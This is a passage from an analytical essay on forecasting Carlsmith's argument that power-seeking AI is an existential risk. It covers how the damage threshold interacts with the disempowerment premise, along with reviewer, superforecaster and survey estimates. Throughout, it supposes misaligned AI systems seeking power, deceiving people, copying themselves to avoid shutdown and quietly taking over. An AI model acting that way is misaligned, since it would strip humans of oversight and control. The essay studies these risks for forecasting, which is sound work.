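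## How moving the threshold changes the probabilities

A forecaster who replaces the trillion-dollar threshold with another figure has to change two of Carlsmith's probabilities. A lower threshold makes the fourth premise more likely and the fifth less likely. If disempowerment always involves damage above either threshold, and she adjusts both probabilities correctly, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe stays the same.

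### Weight moves between the fourth and fifth steps

Let *T* be the threshold in dollars and *D* be disempowerment. All the probabilities below assume that the first three premises are true.

- *S*(*T*) is the probability that misaligned power-seeking causes more than *T* of damage by 2070. This is the fourth step.
- *Q*(*T*) is the probability of disempowerment if the damage passes *T*. This is the fifth step.
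- P(*D*) is the probability of disempowerment, however much damage there is.

If every disempowerment involves more than *T* of damage, then

P(*D*) = *S*(*T*) × *Q*(*T*)

Moving the threshold, like adding a step, can't change P(*D*), so if *S*(*T*) rises, *Q*(*T*) has to fall in proportion.

Carlsmith's estimates of 65% for his fourth premise and 40% for his fifth multiply to 26%. Suppose, for illustration, that a lower threshold would raise the fourth premise to 85% and a higher one would lower it to 45%. The figures in the last two columns of the table are also multiplied by the probabilities of his other four premises.

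| Threshold | Fourth step, *S*(*T*) | Fifth step, *Q*(*T*) | Product | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 if the fifth step stays at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 85% | 31% | 26% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| $1 trillion | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Higher | 45% | 58% | 26% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

In 100 hypothetical worlds where the first three premises are true, damage passes a trillion dollars in 65, and humans lose power in 26 of those, so the fifth step is 26 out of 65. Damage passes the lower threshold in 85 worlds. In the 20 extra worlds, damage stops short of a trillion dollars and humans keep power by assumption, so the fifth step becomes 26 out of 85. Raising the threshold instead removes 20 of the original 65 worlds, all of them ones in which people recovered from very large failures, and the fifth step becomes 26 out of 45.

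Dividing *S* at a higher threshold by *S* at a lower one gives the probability that damage which passes the lower threshold also passes the higher one. In the table, damage that reaches a trillion dollars has a 45 ÷ 65 ≈ 69% chance of reaching the higher threshold. Soares's narrow-band argument implies a ratio close to 100%, while Aschenbrenner, who expects people to correct most failures, would presumably put it much lower. Asking both of them for *S* at several thresholds would show more clearly where they disagree than asking only about a trillion dollars.

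### Why people may adjust only one number

Carlsmith's 40% chance that an AI disaster ends in disempowerment applies only to disasters above his threshold, so a forecaster who changes the threshold can't reuse that number. She may also picture the same vivid failure, such as a collapse of the banking system, whether the threshold is $100 billion or $10 trillion. Her probability for the fifth step would then hardly change.

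A threshold can also move unintentionally when forecasters change what they count as damage. In the invented example of harm from many systems, leaving out theft and extra security cut the total from $1.45 trillion to $0.55 trillion, which has the same effect as making the threshold 2.6 times as high. Two forecasters who count damage differently are therefore using different thresholds even if both say "a trillion dollars".

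This causes trouble when people combine estimates from different forecasters. Suppose one forecaster uses the lower threshold and gives 85% for the fourth step and 31% for the fifth, while another uses the higher threshold and gives 45% and 58%. Although they agree completely about disempowerment, a reader who takes the fourth step from the first forecaster and the fifth from the second gets an overall risk of 9.7%, and one who does the reverse gets 2.7%. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests the safer approach of keeping the structure of someone's argument and filling in your own probabilities.

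Even careful forecasters find conditional probabilities difficult. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely various possible warning signs of danger from AI were, and how likely human extinction from AI by 2100 would be if each one occurred. Many of their first answers were incoherent because they implied that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall. The survey flagged these answers and prompted people to revise them.

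The same check would catch a failure to adjust Carlsmith's fifth step when the step is left too high, but not when it is left too low. Suppose a forecaster thinks disempowerment is 26% likely, accepts 85% for a lower damage threshold and leaves the fifth step at 40%. The two steps multiply to 34%, which is impossible because it exceeds her 26%. If she instead raises the threshold, accepts 45% and leaves the fifth step at 40%, they multiply to 18%, which is coherent as long as the other 8 points come from disempowerment with damage below the threshold.

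McCaslin and colleagues also had the same superforecasters' answers from an earlier round, in which they spent about a minute on each question instead of twenty. For events by 2030, the correlation between their earlier and later conditional probabilities was only 0.2, although the wording of some questions had changed. For events between 2050 and 2070, it was 0.92. The 2030 result suggests that some people's conditional probabilities are too unstable for a change from 40% to 31% to be detectable.

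### How much a realistic change matters

The size of the error depends on how quickly *S*(*T*) falls as the threshold rises. Nobody has measured this, but we can get a sense of scale by assuming that each tenfold increase in the threshold cuts *S*(*T*) by a quarter, starting from Carlsmith's 65% at a trillion dollars. The assumption can't hold below about $30 billion, where it would put *S*(*T*) above 100%, but it is reasonable for thresholds close to a trillion dollars.

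| Change | Equivalent threshold | Fourth step | Correct fifth step | Catastrophe by 2070 if the fifth step stays at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Leave out theft and extra security instead of counting every cost | $2.6 trillion | 58% | 45% | 4.6% |
| Keep the threshold at 1% of world output until 2070, with 3% growth | $4.3 trillion | 54% | 48% | 4.3% |
| Use the ten trillion that Soares offered | $10 trillion | 49% | 53% | 3.9% |

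Ignoring inflation makes little difference. Someone who reads the figure as a trillion of today's dollars rather than 2021 dollars lowers the threshold by about a sixth, and should raise their probability for the fourth step by only a percentage point or two.

None of these errors changes the final estimate by more than about a quarter, which is small compared with the 1% to 40% range that Carlsmith got by varying his premises. The errors would be larger if *S*(*T*) fell faster. For example, if each tenfold increase in the threshold halved *S*(*T*), a forecaster who raised the threshold to ten trillion and left the fifth step unchanged would halve her estimate of catastrophe.

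### Disempowerment without much damage

So far, every disempowerment has involved damage above the threshold. AI systems that secretly built up companies, or that humans could not afford to remove, might break this rule. Let *R*(*T*) be the probability of disempowerment if misaligned power-seeking never causes more than *T* of damage. The full formula is then

P(*D*) = *S*(*T*) × *Q*(*T*) + (1 − *S*(*T*)) × *R*(*T*)

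This is the law of total probability, which divides the future into cases where something happens and cases where it doesn't, and adds up the risk in both. Carlsmith's fourth premise fails in 35% of cases. If humans lose power in 5% of those,

P(*D*) = 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.278

and his overall estimate rises from 5.1% to about 5.5%. If humans lose power in 20% of those cases, P(*D*) is 0.33 and the overall estimate is about 6.5%. For quiet takeovers alone to use up the two points that Carlsmith allows, at most, for catastrophes outside his premises, *R*(*T*) would have to be about 29%.

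A figure that high seems unlikely at Carlsmith's threshold. In many of the cases in the 35%, people heeded warnings or the systems were too limited to do much harm, and disempowerment should be rare in those. If a fifth of the 35% are worlds where misaligned systems are quietly gaining power, and those systems succeed half the time, *R*(*T*) would be 10% and the overall estimate 5.8%. A forecaster who expects safety training to remove violent behaviour more easily than the tendency to seek power should give a higher estimate.

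Including quiet takeovers also makes the estimate depend on the threshold for anyone who multiplies only the fourth and fifth steps. Their product is the probability of disempowerment with damage above *T*, which can only fall or stay the same as *T* rises. If P(*D*) is 33% and a trillion-dollar threshold covers 26 points of it, a threshold of $10 trillion might cover only 22. The overall estimate would then fall from 5.1% to 4.3%, even if the forecaster had judged both steps correctly. The missing risk would be disempowerment without damage above *T*, the second half of the formula, which Carlsmith's six premises don't include.

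Forecasters seem to see some risk of extinction even when no warning comes. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters to imagine that none of four danger signs had appeared, including a million unintended deaths from AI and an AI that its developers had to shut down for seeking power. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction fell to 0.3 times its previous level. Some of the remaining risk may reflect timing, because the deadlines for the signs were 2030 and 2050, while extinction could come at any time before 2100.

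### A threshold that is worth asking about

If changing the threshold doesn't change the true probability of disempowerment, a forecaster can choose the threshold that helps her most. A threshold helps if learning whether the damage had passed it would change her estimate of that probability.

One way to measure this is value of information, which McCaslin and colleagues use, as do Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability *p*, entropy is

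*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is zero if the event is certain or impossible, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. Now let *q* be the probability that damage passes the threshold, *d*₁ the probability of disempowerment if it does, and *d*₀ the probability if it doesn't. The value of finding out is the expected fall in entropy:

value = *H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*d*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*d*₀)

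Here *p* is the probability of disempowerment before anyone knows about the damage. Dividing by *H*(*p*) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove.

If every disempowerment passes the threshold and there is no deadline before 2070, this measure always favours a higher threshold. In the first table, the lower threshold removes 9% of the uncertainty about disempowerment, Carlsmith's removes 24%, and the higher one removes 47%. A threshold that only a takeover could cross would remove all of it, but crossing that threshold would be the same event as disempowerment. Its probability would be just as hard to estimate, and nobody would learn whether it had been crossed until it was too late to act.

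The solution is to ask about damage by an earlier date. The next table shows what a forecaster would learn by 2040 if she accepts the first three premises and gives disempowerment by 2070 a 26% chance. The probabilities are invented, but each row is consistent with the 26%.

| Damage by 2040 | Chance of passing it | Disempowerment if passed | Disempowerment if not passed | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
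| More than $10 billion | 95% | 27% | 7% | 1% |
| More than $1 trillion | 30% | 54% | 14% | 14% |
| More than $100 trillion | 2% | 95% | 25% | 4% |

Damage nearly always exceeds the $10 billion threshold, so learning that it did would barely change a forecaster's estimate. Damage above $100 trillion, about a year of world output, would change her mind completely, but it almost never occurs without a takeover. The $1 trillion threshold is the most useful of the three because damage is reasonably likely to fall on either side of it, and either result would change her estimate.

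A different forecaster would need a different threshold. Someone who doubts that AI systems will seek power at all might give $10 billion of damage by 2040 a 10% chance, so crossing that threshold would be a big surprise to them. Carlsmith's probability that the first four premises all hold is 13.5%, so a trillion dollars of damage is already rather unlikely for someone who hasn't yet accepted the first three.

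### What the conditional trees study found

McCaslin and colleagues, most of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to find informative events by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would raise their estimate a lot. The resulting chains of events are called conditional trees.

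Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than more probable, less dramatic ones, and the interviewers thought their own technique might have encouraged this. The question writers partly corrected for it when they turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions, adjusting thresholds if a question seemed too close to a certain yes or no.

None of the questions set the threshold at a trillion dollars of damage. The money thresholds ran from $10,000, for an incident in which an AI deceived people about its plans, to $10 billion, for harm caused by a company that would not have occurred without the company's AI systems. The thresholds for deaths ran from 100 to more than a million. If each death is counted as $7 million of damage, a million deaths would equal $7 trillion.

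Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of the questions. The table gives their averages for five of them.

| Event | Deadline | Chance of happening | Estimate of extinction if it happens | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 23 times as high | 6.3% |
| AI systems cut off many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13 times as high | 3.6% |
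| Developers try to shut down an AI that cost at least $5 million, after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 times as high | 1.6% |
| An AI from a leading laboratory behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 3.2 times as high | 1.0% |
| AI systems do a large amount of buying on their own | 2030 | 35% | Unchanged | 0.02% |

The top two questions each scored well mainly because of one person. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would cut people off from money or voting, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The others, on average, would hardly have changed their estimates. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant, so the ranking is weak evidence for a very high threshold.

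The shutdown question was the most robust when McCaslin and colleagues resampled the answers. It has no damage threshold, and its list of power-seeking behaviour includes an AI opening a crypto wallet, so it would count the Bitcoin wallet case that would make Carlsmith's fourth premise trivial if it had no threshold. The two judgements are compatible because Carlsmith's reader has accepted that misaligned systems are hard to avoid, whereas these superforecasters put extinction from AI at about 0.25% and would learn something from seeing an AI seek power at all. The list also includes hacking, so the attack on Hugging Face may already have met the condition, if OpenAI's response counts as trying to disable the system.

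The method seems to have worked. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, such as whether a language model would beat a top chess player. For later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the sample was very small and that there is little evidence that people can forecast accurately over decades.

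Better questions may still do little to settle the argument between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people from the two camps spend eight weeks looking for questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics found questions about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking most informative, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research.

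AI systems are not yet much help in finding such events. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose intermediate questions for 293 prediction markets, then measured how far each market's price moved when the answers to those questions came out. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random dates.

Prediction markets often list the same event at several thresholds, as Dai and colleagues note, such as an interest rate cut of a quarter point and one of at least half a point. A survey about the fourth premise could do the same to avoid relying on one figure. It could ask for the chance of damage above $10 billion, $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion, each by 2040 and by 2070, together with the chance of disempowerment above and below each figure. The chance of passing a threshold should never rise as the threshold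 does, and for a given date every threshold should give the same total chance of disempowerment. If a forecaster's totals differ, she has changed her estimate for one step but not for the other.

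## What reviewers and forecasters have estimated

Two groups have estimated the probability of the fourth premise as Carlsmith worded it, with the trillion-dollar threshold. The first is the reviewers Open Philanthropy invited, from 2021 onwards, to assess his report, and the second is the 21 superforecasters Good Judgment surveyed in 2022. Other projects have asked about AI disasters at lower or higher thresholds, usually with a wider range of causes.

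### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, chose the reviewers, so they are not a representative sample of any profession. They include philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith describes the two anonymous reviewers as a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

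Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for a rough probability for each premise, and said it wanted only "a loose sense" of their views on some imprecise claims. Reviewers may have anchored on Carlsmith's own numbers, which appeared in the report and near the end of the form. Aschenbrenner openly adopted three of Carlsmith's first four, including the 65%.

The table covers the eleven reviewers who gave separate answers for the fourth and fifth steps. Multiplying each reviewer's two answers gives the probability of disempowerment if the first three steps hold. The next column shows the product of the answers for the first four steps, which is the probability that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070.

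| Reviewer | Fourth step | Fifth step | Fourth × fifth | Trillion-dollar failure by 2070 | Own overall estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 47% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 39% | 30% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% | 2% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 14% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 9% | 3.5% |
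| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 1% | No third-step answer | Under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.0045% | 0.00002% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *40%* | *26%* | *13.5%* | *5%* |

Soares is missing because he gave a single 95% for everything from deployment to catastrophe.

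The median answer for the fourth step is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's, but the answers range from 10% to 95%. Some of that spread arises because reviewers account for the same opinion at different steps. Anonymous 1 is optimistic that warning shots and feedback will prevent high-impact failures, and gives the fourth step only 10%. Aschenbrenner is also optimistic about correction, but he thinks damage on the scale of climate change is quite plausible, since a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI. He therefore keeps the fourth step at 65% and accounts for his optimism in the fifth. Multiplying the two steps gives similar results, 9% for Anonymous 1 and 13% for Aschenbrenner.

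The two anonymous reviewers may have been imagining different kinds of event. Anonymous 2 thinks failures that cause over a trillion dollars in damage are likely, and that people almost always survive them without being disempowered. This makes sense if a trillion dollars is a modest total to reach over several decades. Anonymous 1 thinks such failures are rare and nearly always lead to disempowerment, which makes sense if only a system that was already out of control could do so much damage.

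The rank correlation between reviewers' estimates for the fourth and fifth steps gives a rough check on how common this was. It runs from −1 if the two orderings are opposite to 1 if they are identical. If reviewers agreed about the danger but read the threshold differently, those with higher estimates for the fourth step would have lower ones for the fifth, and the correlation would be negative. If they read the threshold the same way but disagreed about the danger, the more worried reviewers would be higher on both, and it would be positive. It is about 0.8 for the nine named reviewers, so they seem to disagree mainly about the danger. Adding the two anonymous reviewers cuts it to about 0.3, although two people can easily shift it that much in a group of eleven.

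A low overall estimate doesn't imply a low probability for the fourth or fifth step. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both estimate 2% overall, but Wallace's estimate is low because he gives APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. He suspects that people will need to understand what motivates AI systems before they can build APS systems. He is among the most pessimistic reviewers about what would happen if people did build them and safe ones were much harder to make.

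### Complaints about the trillion-dollar wording

Garfinkel found the fourth and fifth premises hard to evaluate separately because he was very unsure what a trillion dollars of damage should look like. His examples were wrecked infrastructure, a financial crash, a pandemic, a policy that slows economic growth, the break-up of a valuable company, and political unrest. Some of these would require much more frightening misalignment than others. He would have preferred to skip the fourth premise and estimate permanent disempowerment directly, so his 50% may partly reflect doubt about what the question meant.

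Carlsmith agreed that the wording is somewhat ambiguous. He added that AI systems could "outgrow" human institutions without causing any damage, for example if they had their own thriving economy and expanded into space much faster than humans did.

Garfinkel also applied his own threshold to the third premise. Because some power-seeking seemed mild to him, he assumed "some minimum level of seriousness" when he gave a 15% probability that safe systems would be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. This condition should make the fourth premise more likely, because it already excludes systems whose misbehaviour is trivial. His probabilities for the third and fourth premises multiply to 7.5%, compared with 26% for Carlsmith, and it is impossible to tell how much of that gap comes from the extra condition.

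The fifth premise has similar problems. For the most part, Aschenbrenner counted only catastrophic disempowerment, not cases where AI systems gain power but are only subtly misaligned. He gave the sixth premise 50%, and noted that it would have been lower if he had counted the subtle cases under the fifth. Garfinkel was unsure whether to imagine a single decisive disaster or a gradual loss of power, with different systems taking a little more each year.

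Carlsmith replied that he puts most weight on two possibilities. In one, a group of AI systems gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the other, misaligned systems worldwide gain power within a fairly short period, perhaps under five years, because of incentives, human weaknesses and failures to coordinate. He is more optimistic about slower versions because people would have time to notice. So fairly little of his 40% for the fifth step comes from the slow accumulation of small thefts that a literal reading of the fourth premise allows.

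Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner disagreed about what a large warning would achieve. Aschenbrenner could imagine a scary failure that people contain, followed by a moratorium on such systems while researchers use narrower AI to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith thought this might require a narrow band of capability, in which a system could frighten governments into halting a profitable industry worldwide but could not disempower humanity. Soares makes much the same objection to Carlsmith. This objection does not contradict Carlsmith's 60% chance that people avoid disempowerment after a trillion-dollar failure, since they might contain one without a global moratorium, but it makes 60% look rather high.

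Rohin Shah, who summarized the report in the Alignment Newsletter, entered his own probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's and got a total of 3%. He later thought he had underestimated the fourth step and raised the total to about 4%, which implies that he raised the fourth probability by about a third and left the fifth unchanged. Leaving the fifth unchanged is correct only if the extra failures he was now counting are as likely to end in disempowerment as the ones he had in mind before.

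### Twenty-one superforecasters

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by a cryptocurrency company, started the Good Judgment project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the company collapsed. The superforecasters answered almost the same questions as the invited reviewers, including the same sentence about trillion-dollar damage. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. In September 2022 the superforecasters worked alone.

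Their answers for the fourth step ran from 0.001% to 100%, with a median of 30%.

| Fourth step | Forecasters | What the same people gave for the fifth step |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 2 | 1%, 29% |
| 1% to 7% | 5 | 0%, 50%, 0.5%, under 0.5%, 5% |
| 15% to 30% | 4 | 1%, 33%, 40%, 70% |
| 35% to 50% | 6 | 20%, 0.1%, 15%, 4%, 20%, 10% |
| 60% to 100% | 4 | 1%, 30%, 12%, 20% |

The two extreme answers are especially odd because both forecasters had given the third premise 100%, meaning they were certain that safe systems would be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. One then thought a trillion-dollar failure was certain, while the other gave it one chance in 100,000. They probably disagreed about whether anyone would deploy such systems, or imagined very different amounts of damage.

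In this group, forecasters' answers on the fourth and fifth steps are barely related, with a rank correlation of about 0.2. This could happen if some forecasters disagreed about the danger and others about the meaning of the threshold, but careless answers could also explain it.

The ten superforecasters who were AI experts gave a median of 13.5% for the fourth step, which concerns trillion-dollar failures, compared with 40% for the non-experts. On the fifth step the two groups were close, at 13.5% and 10%. The groups were so small and their answers so scattered that the difference on the fourth step could easily be chance.

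Several people struggled with the definitions. One expert submitted two sets of answers, one for each of two meanings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. One non-expert left the third step blank and gave the sixth a probability of either under 0.5% or 5%. Another gave an overall probability of either 20% or around zero.

After the solo round, Good Judgment put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters also added forecasts. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round and took the median of everyone's final answers. The May 2023 figures come from a different and presumably larger group, so they do not show how far discussion changed the minds of the original 21.

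### Agreement at the threshold, disagreement beyond it

The table multiplies each group's median answers, which Carlsmith also did for the May 2023 figures.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Premise 2 | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Premise 3 | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Premise 4 | 65% | 30% | 25% |
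| Premise 5 | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Premise 6 | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Trillion-dollar failure by 2070** | **13.5%** | **8.6%** | **10.4%** |
| **Disempowerment by 2070** | **5.4%** | **1.2%** | **0.5%** |
| Catastrophe by 2070, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Catastrophe by 2070, median overall answer | – | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith puts the chance of misaligned AI doing a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 at about 14%, and the superforecasters put it at about 10%. These estimates are close because two larger disagreements largely offset each other. The superforecasters think the first three premises of Carlsmith's argument are about twice as likely to all be true (42% against 21%), but that damage on this scale is much less likely to follow if they are (25% against 65%).

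Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that an AI failure causing a trillion dollars in damage would go on to disempower people, while the superforecasters estimate a 5% chance.

Different readings of the threshold can't explain this gap, because they would leave the product of the fourth and fifth steps unchanged, and that product is 26% for Carlsmith and 1.25% for the superforecasters. Carlsmith and the superforecasters must disagree about how well people would correct AI systems, which futures count as permanent disempowerment, or what the first three premises describe. The last is possible because the superforecasters accept those premises in twice as many cases, and some of the extra cases may involve milder problems.

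If a misaligned AI did a trillion dollars of damage in the 2030s, Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment would rise from about 5% to 40%, and the superforecasters' from about 0.5% to 5%. Both had given such a failure similar odds, so it would be weak evidence about which of them was right. People's response would be better evidence, particularly if they shut the systems down and no similar failure occurred in the following years.

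### Multiplied and direct answers

The superforecasters' median overall answer was 0.3% in September 2022 and 1% in May 2023. Multiplying their median answers for the individual stages gives 0.9% for 2022 and 0.2% for 2023. The multiple stage fallacy could explain the 2023 gap, where the product is lower than the overall answer, but not the 2022 gap, where it is higher.

Both gaps can arise even if nobody makes a mistake, because the median for one step can come from a different person than the median for the next. For example, if three forecasters give the fourth and fifth steps 90% and 1%, 50% and 50%, and 1% and 90%, the median for each step is 50%, and the medians multiply to 25%. Yet two of the three think there is less than a 1% chance of both steps happening. Something like this happened in the solo round, where the medians for the fourth and fifth steps multiply to about 4%, but the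 median of the 21 individual products is 1.6%.

Individual answers are better evidence. Most of the 21 forecasters gave overall probabilities close to the product of their own six numbers, so they had probably multiplied them. Two gave much higher figures, one 5% against a product of 0.007% and the other 15% against a product of 0.4%. Both figures are also higher than the probability the same forecaster gave to the first five premises all being true, which is impossible if the overall figure was for all six being true. These two may have been including catastrophes that don't fit Carlsmith's premises, or been reluctant to accept the result of multiplying their own numbers.

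Good Judgment also asked about the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) without dividing that risk into steps. AGI is usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In May 2023 the superforecasters estimated a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Together these imply a risk of 2.4%, more than double their 1% for Carlsmith's argument. Some of the difference may come from the simpler question, but the later deadline, 2200 rather than 2070, could explain all of it.

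Carlsmith has moved only a little towards the superforecasters' numbers. The arguments in their reviews have not changed his mind much, and he is unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He also regards the sixth premise, to which they gave 40%, as largely a question of ethics. But superforecasters generally give lower probabilities than he does even after studying the arguments in some depth. He treats this as evidence and has become somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

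That evidence may be weaker than Carlsmith thought. It rests partly on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and experts. One participant replied to him that their group had barely argued, and that most of the superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in depth.

### Forecasts at other thresholds

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, has asked about two lower thresholds. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars. The median forecast was 75% when 135 people had answered. Another version raises the thresholds to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and its median was 25% when 36 people had answered. By October 2025 the medians had risen to 80% and 40%, with only a few more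 forecasters on each.

For both questions, the AI has to behave unexpectedly. Harm that humans order or cause through negligence, such as failing to monitor a system, does not count. A faulty AI that caused a fatal industrial accident could therefore qualify without seeking power, while an AI that built up power because its owners failed to monitor it might not.

The cause a question specifies can matter more than the amount of damage. Two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. The threshold was a billion dollars, as in the question with a median of 80%, but the cause was much narrower and the deadline much closer.

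On Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, traders gave a 44% chance that an "AI related disaster" would kill a million people or do a trillion dollars of damage before 2070, the same dollar figure and deadline that Carlsmith used. This is more than three times Carlsmith's 13.5%, which is unsurprising if the market counts war, misuse and ordinary malfunctions. One reader asked whether the market would count the roughly trillion-dollar effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became popular, and the rules did not explicitly exclude it. Manifold's numbers for smaller disasters have also been inconsistent. At one point traders gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people but only a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000.

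Larger and more systematic surveys have similar problems of scope. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

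The superforecasters do not simply dismiss harm from AI, as their 70% estimate shows. They gave large accidents and attacks a slightly higher chance than the experts did, though they may not be the same superforecasters whom Good Judgment surveyed. This fits the 2023 result, in which superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about permanent loss of control.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a disaster in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before the death toll got that high. Carlsmith has a similar hope about warning shots, but his damage threshold is far lower.

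The experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI records, which reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. By 2031, they expected losses of $46 billion a year if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is more than the $20 billion a year that would satisfy the fourth premise over half a century. But the experts expected much of the growth to come from deepfakes and automated fraud, where AI mostly does what criminals want, so those losses would not count toward the premise.

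Also in 2026, researchers at MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* project surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see some of the others' responses between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the average was still above 5% for every kind.

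The MIT researchers define a catastrophe broadly, to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The 24 risks include environmental harm, inequality and false information, as well as AI pursuing goals that conflict with those of humans. The averages are means, so a few very high answers could have raised them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap a lot, so the answers imply a lower figure, and the separate probabilities can't simply be added up.

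Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, considered deaths alone. In October 2024 they gave a 10% chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years. Their six individual answers ranged from 1% to 40%, and one forecaster admitted to wavering between 0.2% and 20%. Another showed how the highest answer came about. This forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within the decade, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it did and 20% if it did not:

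0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The 70% covers war and misuse as well as AI takeover, so much of it is about what people would do with very powerful AI.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, lower threshold | Malfunction causing 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | Malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 40% |
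| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | 1% (slow progress), 5% (rapid progress) |
| MIT | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
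| Samotsvety | Over a million deaths in one year, including war and misuse | 2034 | 10% |

Sorting these estimates by severity and interpolating between them would not give the probability that misaligned power-seeking causes a trillion dollars in damage, because all of them also count other harms, and each counts a different set. Someone could consistently assign 80% to the Metaculus question and 1% to Carlsmith's fourth premise if they expected many faulty systems but no power-seeking ones.

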